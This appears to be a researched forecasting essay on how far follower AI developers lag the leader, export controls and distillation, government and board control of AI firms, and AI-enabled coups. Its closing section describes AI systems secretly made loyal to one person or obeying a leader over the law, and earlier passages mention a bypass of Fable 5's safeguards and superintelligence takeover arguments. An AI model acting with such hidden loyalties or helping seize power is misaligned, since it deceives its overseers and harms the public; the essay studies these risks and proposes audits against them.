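Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights. The lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. The lag is therefore shortest on release days, and measuring it only then understates the average. If a follower releases a model that is two months behind and then nothing for six months, its lag grows from two months to eight and averages five.

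Epoch AI avoids this problem by calculating the lag for every day in a period and averaging the results. It combines many benchmarks into one index and resamples the scores many times to allow for uncertainty. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it does better in at least 5% of the resamples, a rule that favors the open-weight model. From January to May 2026 the average lag was four months by this rule, but six months if the open-weight model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's.

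The table compares these figures with others. AISI tested models on hacking tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for the same kind of task. Epoch AI has also compared the US and China since 2023. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* gives DeepSeek's own estimate.

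| Estimate by | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Open and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | 2023 to about January 2026 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
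| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Spring 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 and the best models | Spring 2026 | 3–6 months |

#### Why the measures disagree

Estimates of the lag differ partly because of the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and makers of open-weight models may do so more than others. Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

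CAISI used private tests as well as public ones, which may be why its figure is higher than DeepSeek's. It also found that the gap between the countries was widening, while an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. Both CAISI and DeepSeek have an interest in the answer.

A follower can also be within a point of the leader's score and still be several months late, if the best score has hardly risen in that time. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, convinced many people that China had caught up. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that put the gap between open and closed models at close to zero percentage points soon afterwards. But R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure, further than Kimi K3 was in 2026.

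A single release can change the lag greatly. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3, released less than a month before R1, 9.8 months behind. Trends drawn through such data aren't very reliable. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a line through the results of one benchmark to project that the lag would reach zero on that date. Doubleword didn't take this projection seriously, because 18 benchmarks together showed a steady lag of about five months. Raschka's measure put the lag at three months on that date.

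All these estimates leave out unreleased models. A company possesses a model from the day it works, which may be long before the public can use it. If the leader starts waiting longer to release its models, the measured lag will shrink even though its real lead hasn't changed.

The estimates also depend on the follower being able to run the model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. So a large company with its own data centre lags much less than a small firm or an individual.

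### Slowing the followers

A follower can move faster than a leader because it doesn't have to discover everything itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow. Chinese developers can use efficiency improvements that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training material and learn from published research. They may also benefit from spies and smuggled chips.

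China is close behind the United States considering how little computing power it has. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much. At the growth rates Davidson and colleagues use, computing power for training and algorithmic efficiency together grow nearly 13-fold each year. A developer with equally good algorithms but a sixteenth of the computing power would therefore be about 13 months behind. The real lag is about half that, though the comparison is crude because no company trains a model with its whole country's chips.

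#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). That number suggests the developers found the answers useful, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved.

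People who have examined Kimi K3 disagree about how much distillation contributed to it. The White House said that Moonshot built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, but some AI experts doubt this, according to Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*. Moonshot credits changes to the model's architecture. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that distillation contributed relatively little, if anything. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation clearly helped but is far from the whole explanation, and notes that Kimi K3 was by far the largest open-weight model at the time.

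The best evidence may come from what happens when American companies block distillation. The Business Times reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, distillation mattered to at least one leading Chinese developer. The effect of blocking distillation will be hard to measure from now on, because the United States restricted chips at almost the same time.

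tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that distillation deserves particular attention because American companies can do something about it. They separate what China could achieve with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States. If most of its progress comes from the United States, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the slowdown.

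#### Export controls

American export controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips, but many rented them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from these chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot relies heavily on these data centres. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to them entirely, according to a person who spoke to The Business Times.

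The follower in the earlier example releases a model two months behind the leader. If it took twelve months to release the next one instead of six, its average lag would rise from five months to eight. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* similarly reports that a gap of three to six months could grow to as many as nine. China as a whole may fall behind less than Moonshot, since another Chinese company could release something better in the meantime. A shortage of chips also gives companies a reason to use them more efficiently. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 perform as well as models about three or four times its size.

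China has also proposed controls, in a draft published on 16 October 2026 that covers 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but not foreign customers' access through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, so it wouldn't stop companies from publishing weights. But the government could later use the licences to hold some models back, which would make it harder for foreigners to tell how far behind China is.

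American officials and companies want a larger lead in AI partly because it would give them time to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

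### From months to power

The same lead in months can mean a small advantage or an enormous one. Suppose the follower goes through the same stages of progress as the leader, but some months later. If capability doubles at a constant rate, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 6-month lead |
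|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

With a six-month lead, an actor whose capability doubles yearly is 1.4 times as capable as its rival, while one whose capability doubles monthly is 64 times as capable. A leader's advantage in capability can therefore grow even if its lead in months stays the same. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3. He puts it about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but adds that "the months are denser now".

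The formula applies to the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were about 4.4 months behind on this measure and that closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months. The best closed models could therefore do tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones. Mozilla also estimated that open models' task length doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Doubleword's line is a reason not to rely on such extrapolations.

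A model that is only modestly behind in general ability can be unable to do a particular task at all. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. But British and American government testers also asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The leading American models took full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A government that wants to break into a rival's computers may care more about that gap than about an average over many benchmarks.

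### Could a lead become decisive?

Bostrom argues that the first project to build superintelligence could get a decisive strategic advantage if its AI improved quickly enough. If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably complete this transition before the next one had started it. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. If it took months or years, either could happen.

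The United States didn't take over the world during its atomic monopoly. Bostrom argues that human governments face obstacles that a superintelligent system might not, such as internal disagreement and a fear of risking everything on one attempt. This argument is more convincing for an AI that acts on its own than for one controlled by a government or company, whose leaders would still have to agree on what to do.

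In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argues that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't require a sudden jump, because the value of a lead depends on how much progress it contains. If AI gradually makes research ten times as fast, a one-year lead contains as much progress as a ten-year lead used to, and ten years of progress can be a very large advantage in war. Kokotajlo later wrote that one of the essay's key arguments was flawed.

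His argument depends on what happens to the lead. If imitation speeds up as much as invention, the follower's lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time and the leader's advantage stays the same. A six-month lag when capability doubles yearly gives the leader the same 1.4-fold advantage as a two-week lag when it doubles monthly.

The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026, even though METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that progress has sped up. These findings support Kokotajlo's view. On hacking, however, AISI found that the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025 but only four to seven months in mid-2026. Neither set of figures covers a period in which AI did most of the research.

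People who expect AI to spread widely can point out that rivals have stayed within a year of the leader almost throughout the current boom, despite export controls and far less computing power. That gives rivals many chances to learn, steal or buy what they lack before anyone gets far ahead. The argument is weaker if the leader stops selling access to its best models, because rivals could no longer distill them and would have less idea of what to copy.

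Even an enormous advantage in AI might not let its holder dominate others. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons probably help deter an attack. A decisive advantage would require a way to neutralise such weapons or make their owners give in without a fight. AI might find one, but the ratio in the formula can't show how large a lead that would take.

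Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, for example by tampering with the training of the rival's AI or by attacking its data centres and power stations. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already exists. If they are right, the leader might be stopped before it could use its advantage, even if nobody had caught up.

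Sabotage has a weaker record than this argument requires. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them and later had many more. Sabotage also requires warning. A rival could see new chip factories and power stations being built, but it might see little sign of an intelligence explosion that needed only better software. A government might also reasonably fear that an attack would start the war it was trying to avoid.

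### Adoption after invention

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that being first to invent a technology matters less to a country's economic power than how widely its firms adopt it. The argument applies mainly to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use but which take decades to spread. Ding thinks countries gain most when they have many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs.

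In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and much scientific research, but the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through its industries, and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States because it was so strong in memory chips and consumer electronics. Ding argues that Japan didn't, partly because computers spread more widely through the American economy.

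By this account, today's AI benchmarks measure the less important contest. Chinese models' share of companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT. An American firm that uses one of these models well raises American productivity, so much of the gain goes to the United States even though the developer is Chinese. But closed models took 96% of spending on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, Tom's Hardware reports.

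Ding's historical cases unfolded over decades, which gave followers time to train engineers and rebuild factories. AI might shorten that time by doing much of the engineering itself. A country that depends on foreign closed models could also lose access to them before its firms finish adopting them, as Anthropic's customers did for two weeks in June 2026. Ding's thesis is therefore a good guide to who will gain if AI spreads slowly and stays available, but a much weaker one if a leader pulls far ahead within a year and keeps its best models to itself.

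## From possession to control: who can direct, restrict or seize the technology

Whoever builds a technology may have to obey somebody else about how to use it, so a forecast can name the right builder and the wrong controller. Suppose a forecaster gives an 85% chance that a company will be first to build a transformative technology and a 15% chance that a state will. The forecaster also thinks that, if a company is first, there is a 40% chance that a government will take over the direction of its project. The chance that a state ends up in control is then

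0.15 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.49

That is more than three times the chance that a state builds the technology.

Several parties can override an organization that possesses a technology. Its government can use the law or force, its board can dismiss its leaders, its suppliers can withhold what it needs, and its staff can refuse to work. An AI system may also fail to do what the organization wants.

These parties have different powers. It is usually easier to restrict a technology, by delaying or stopping its use, than to direct it, which means getting people to build or use it in a particular way. Seizing it means taking a working copy or the whole organisation. A forecast of "government control" could mean any of these three, and their probabilities may be very different.

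### Will governments take more control?

Jade Leung's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, tries to forecast who will control strategic general-purpose technologies, which have great economic value and also affect national security. Leung models how the goals and resources of the state, firms and researchers fit together or clash over the life of a technology. For example, a state may need a firm's engineers, while the firm wants to sell to foreign buyers the state distrusts. Leung found that the model captured much of the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and then used it to make predictions about AI.

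| Leung's forecast | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legislation will constrain AI firms more | The main new federal restrictions came from the executive, while Congress was still considering bills |
| Firms will face more pressure to serve national defence | The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its models |
| Some firms will sell to the state with little friction | OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic |
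| Researchers will lose political influence | Unclear |
| The state will exert more control, through tools such as export controls | The Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market |

The last forecast has held up very well, even under an administration that seemed unlikely to fulfil it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes how officials who had promised to keep government out of the industry's way intervened case by case, without clear rules. That suggests the pressure towards state control doesn't depend much on which party is in power.

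#### The June order and the pre-release framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to design a framework for examining the most capable AI models. Developers would voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a compulsory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent its letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

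The department acted after reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things.

The shutdown ended on 1 July, when the government lifted its ban. The terms may matter more than the shutdown itself because they give the government a continuing say in what Anthropic does. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

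The US government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it waited until July for permission to release it widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that "voluntary" no longer meant much. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the executive order.

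Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but refused to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether companies can share their models with foreign governments. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) contrasts this with older export controls, under which the government kept its testing methods secret but published thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, so a company could look up whether the rules applied to it. With AI, companies and forecasters can only infer the rules from what the government does.

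#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to direct a model's use as well as restrict it. Under a July 2025 contract, Claude became the first frontier model approved for classified networks, with restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon later asked Anthropic to waive both restrictions and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, making it the first American company to receive that designation. The designation allows the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in government work.

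The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed about them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains the rulings:

- In August a federal court in California struck down the designation under a defence procurement law. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out in public.
- In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. It saw no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, and held that the law doesn't require malice. It was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it with updates.

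Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In mid-November the ruling still stood, so government contractors had to treat the designation as binding. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the ruling could extend the law from hostile suppliers to any domestic company whose restrictions hinder the government. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

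In 2026, the US government found it much easier to restrict Anthropic than to direct it. It shut down two models worldwide in one evening, but in November Anthropic was still in court, having refused to waive the two restrictions. The majority's reasoning also implies that a customer never fully controls a model that somebody else trains. The judges worried that a defence system might not act as expected because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

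#### What would count against the forecast

Leung's thesis predicts that state control will "likely grow", without a number or a date, so supporters could count almost any new intervention as a success. A fair test has to say in advance what would count as a failure. Reasonable candidates would be:

- a leading developer releases a model against the government's wishes and suffers no penalty;
- a court rules that export controls can't be a way of taking a model away from American customers;
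- Congress limits what the executive can do to AI companies and doesn't give another body the same power;
- open-weight models get so good that blocking a company's release no longer keeps the capability from anyone.

In the early 1990s, American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but let officials decrypt them with a stored key. Companies and privacy campaigners fought the proposal, strong encryption spread abroad despite the export law, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of its controls on commercial encryption. A forecaster who expected state control to keep growing would have been right for only a few years.

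Courts are a less dependable check than they seem. According to Just Security, they would immediately block mandatory licensing unless an existing legal power or a new law authorized it. But judges can rule only if somebody sues, and companies may prefer to give in. The June shutdown ended with a private agreement after 19 days. In March, Anthropic did sue over the Pentagon's designation, but it waited more than five months for the first of the two rulings. If a developer's lead lasts only a few months, the courts may not rule on who should control the technology until that lead is gone.

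### From licensing to nationalisation

A state can gain a good deal of control without owning anything.

| State action | What the state gains | Why expect it | Why doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Power to delay or refuse a release | It already happens informally | A formal system needs a law |
| Compulsion | Power to order particular work | It is quick in an emergency | Skilled staff can leave |
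| Gradual nationalisation | A say in security, research and release | Each step is small and cheap | The next government can undo it |
| Full nationalisation | Ownership and direction of the project | A war, a disaster or a rival's breakthrough could justify it | It is expensive, disruptive and legally difficult |

*Soft Nationalization* (2024), by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, argues that the US government is unlikely to take over AI companies outright and will instead add controls one at a time as AI becomes more important to national security. The conditions that Lutnick attached to Fable 5's return fit this prediction well. The government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, which shows that it is willing to buy part of a strategically important company.

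The weakness of "gradual nationalisation" as a forecast is that nobody can say exactly when it has happened. The 2026 measures fall well short of the IAPS workshop's definition of a government-led project, because delaying a release doesn't stop development, and testing a model for 30 days is not the same as having a copy to use.

#### A government monopoly

Full nationalisation is one of four scenarios that the think tank RAND put to technologists, policymakers and scholars. In this scenario, described in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), fear of a catastrophe leads the US government to seize control of AI development, perhaps together with allies. Through nationalisation and regulation, the US and a few partners such as the United Kingdom gain a monopoly on computing resources, data centres, advanced algorithms and talent. Other governments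 then start their own programmes because they worry about being left behind.

In the other scenarios, American companies continue to lead, Chinese organisations make an unexpected breakthrough, or governments and companies form an international consortium. Pavel and colleagues gave no probabilities. They also thought AI lacked obvious inputs for a government to control because computing power was so widely available. That looks less true now that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, which makes a monopoly easier to imagine than it was in 2023.

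Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much firmer prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would come to see superintelligence as a matter of national security and no start-up could protect it from foreign spies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also expects governments to get more involved as AI becomes strategically important. MIRI says it has seen no credible account of how today's light regulation could last.

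The US government has taken over private industries, but it needs a legal basis to do so. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, during the First World War, using a power that Congress had granted the year before, and the government ran them until 1920. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Congress had given him no such power, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ordered the government to return the mills.

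Nationalisation would also be extremely expensive. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion. That is roughly what the United States spends on defence in a year, and OpenAI is only one of several such companies. The company's most valuable staff could still resign after a takeover. A government that can get most of what it wants by asking, as it did with GPT-5.6, has little reason to pay for ownership.

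Public calls for nationalisation have become more common. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs, and Italy's Five Star Movement wants a state-run AI. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for more government oversight but not for nationalisation. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, suspects they want the state to protect them from lawsuits and financial trouble. Such calls are weak evidence that a takeover is coming. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for political control, and that most of these technologies stayed in private hands in the United States.

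Few forecasts give a probability of a government takeover. The IAPS workshop estimated 7% for nationalisation and legal compulsion combined, and Metaculus estimated 12% for a nationalised organisation. Both estimates predate the events of 2026. They also exclude cases where a government waits for a company to succeed and then takes over, so the chance of a takeover at some point should be higher than either figure.

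### International control

Governments could also agree to put a technology under the control of an international body. The best-known attempt is the Baruch Plan of 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the plan for lessons about AI.

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal drafted a detailed plan with the help of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. Bernard Baruch, the first US representative on the commission, made important changes to the plan and presented it in June. Under his version, an international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of nuclear production, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once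 the controls were working.

A few days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and agree on controls later. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while only the United States had the bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have lost its monopoly before anybody could check whether others were building bombs. Negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

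Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. The two countries expected different things from an agreement, had conflicting interests around the world, and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of international control, although it kept negotiating. Forecasters should therefore be careful about treating official support as a sign that something will happen, since the only country with the bomb in 1946 was officially in favour of giving it up.

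Nuclear technology is only loosely comparable to AI. States controlled and funded early nuclear technology, whereas AI companies would probably continue to advance the field whatever governments did. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test far more easily than they can check what a data centre is doing. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. But in 2021, before the United States imposed most of its controls on chips, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than in the early nuclear era.

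They also warn against concluding much from a single case. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from very few cases by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The Baruch Plan is one failure in one attempt, which gives (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or a one-in-three chance of success next time. Counting the failed proposals to put aviation under international control, which began in the 1920s, as a second failure lowers this to one in four. Neither figure is a serious forecast for AI, because the cases weren't chosen at random, but the failure of the Baruch Plan alone can't justify a probability close to zero.

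An agreement only to restrict AI would require less of governments than one to build it together. MIRI wants countries to create the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to use them. Unlike Baruch's plan, such an agreement would not require any state to hand a working system to an international authority, but each state would still need to know that the others had stopped.

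### Inside the company

The most famous struggle for control of an AI company took place in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had complete formal authority, since the non-profit controlled the company and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, had no seat on the board.

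Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Someone forecasting control of OpenAI from its charter would have wrongly expected the board to prevail.

The staff had unusually strong bargaining power. They could have carried on much the same work at Microsoft, leaving the board in charge of a company with almost no employees. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The episode shows that a board that can dismiss a leader may still not control the organisation, although a board with a less popular chief executive might well have won.

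Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* starts from the dispute and discusses requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety. OpenAI now has such a committee, with considerable formal powers.

#### OpenAI's new structure

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI said it had decided to keep the non-profit in control after hearing from them and from civic leaders. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about a quarter of the company, OpenAI Group. But according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Microsoft had a slightly larger stake, about 27%, but appoints no directors.

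The two states attached conditions. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to Delaware News (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the Foundation's safety committee can halt a new AI system it finds dangerous. The states therefore got more detailed promises about who runs OpenAI than the federal government had.

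These arrangements have some weak points. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, and when the restructuring took effect, the Foundation and the company had largely the same directors, who were therefore mostly overseeing themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, was still pressing OpenAI in September to publish enough for the public and the attorneys general to judge whether it follows its mission. The power to replace directors and executives is also much the same power that failed in 2023.

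#### What Microsoft would get

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to treat AGI as a special case. The table draws on *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) and the companies' announcements.

| Date | What the terms said about AGI |
|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner |
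| 2023 | AGI meant systems able to earn early investors the maximum profit due to them, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | An independent panel would verify any claim of AGI; Microsoft's rights to models would continue through 2032 even after AGI |
| April 2026 | Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032, with no mention of AGI |

Under the 2023 definition, OpenAI could have built a system that outperformed people at most work and still had to provide it to Microsoft because the system hadn't yet made enough money. The October 2025 terms moved the decision to outside experts (Microsoft, 2025). Under the current terms, announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison and The Irish Times conclude that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. A person familiar with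 Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty.

If OpenAI sells the first AGI before the end of 2032, Microsoft will probably have rights to it too. The October terms let Microsoft use the weights of OpenAI's models, so both companies might have AGI almost from the start, with hardly any lead between them. But those terms treated models for internal use as research, to which Microsoft had shorter-lived rights, and OpenAI has since begun to phase out sharing research that Microsoft doesn't need for its products. If OpenAI kept its first AGI for its own researchers, Microsoft might get nothing. A forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion inside one company should therefore give the licence much less weight than one who expects AGI to arrive as a product.

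#### Suppliers

The same agreements reduced a supplier's control over a developer. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing power, and in April 2026 it gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models. A cloud company has less power to stop a developer that also rents from others.

A single supplier can still have influence without cutting off access to its computers. Microsoft's job offers in 2023 made the OpenAI staff's threat to leave credible, and findings by Amazon's researchers helped prompt the government's action against Fable 5.

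### Could a small group seize power?

OpenAI's staff could overrule the board because the company needed them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines what would happen if leaders no longer needed many people.

Anyone who wants to seize power has so far depended on soldiers, officials and workers to go along with it. In April 1961 four retired French generals took control of Algiers to stop Algeria's independence. Their coup collapsed within days, partly because conscripts had heard President de Gaulle on their radios and refused to follow them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check in several ways:

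- A head of state or company could replace people with AI systems that obey that leader instead of the law.
- Somebody could secretly make AI systems loyal to one person while they appear to serve a whole army or government.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before others catch up.

A company or state could possess the technology in all these cases, while control passed to a handful of people within it.

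Past coups seem to be evidence against a coup in the countries that lead in AI. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2010. About half succeeded, but hardly any took place in rich, long-established democracies. That record is less reassuring if those countries were safe mainly because too many people would have refused to help, since Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could change that.

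A better objection is that the would-be rulers' opponents would have AI too. Rival developers are typically months behind, and courts, legislatures and armed forces could use AI to detect or resist a plot. This objection is strong if AI improves gradually but weak in the situation the sole-access argument addresses, where one project pulls far ahead and keeps its best systems to itself.

Sceptics can also point out that software can't occupy a capital by itself. Somebody would have to put AI in charge of weapons or persuade armed people to obey it, and armed forces have often been slow to adopt technologies that threaten their senior members. A group with much better AI might not need an army if it could win by persuasion or by disabling its opponents' systems, but there is no precedent for that.

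Developers could reduce the danger by training AI systems to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power, and by letting outside auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such measures. Most people in a company or government would have a reason to support them, since most would lose from a seizure of power. But the leaders who would have to accept these limits are also the people best placed to remove them.

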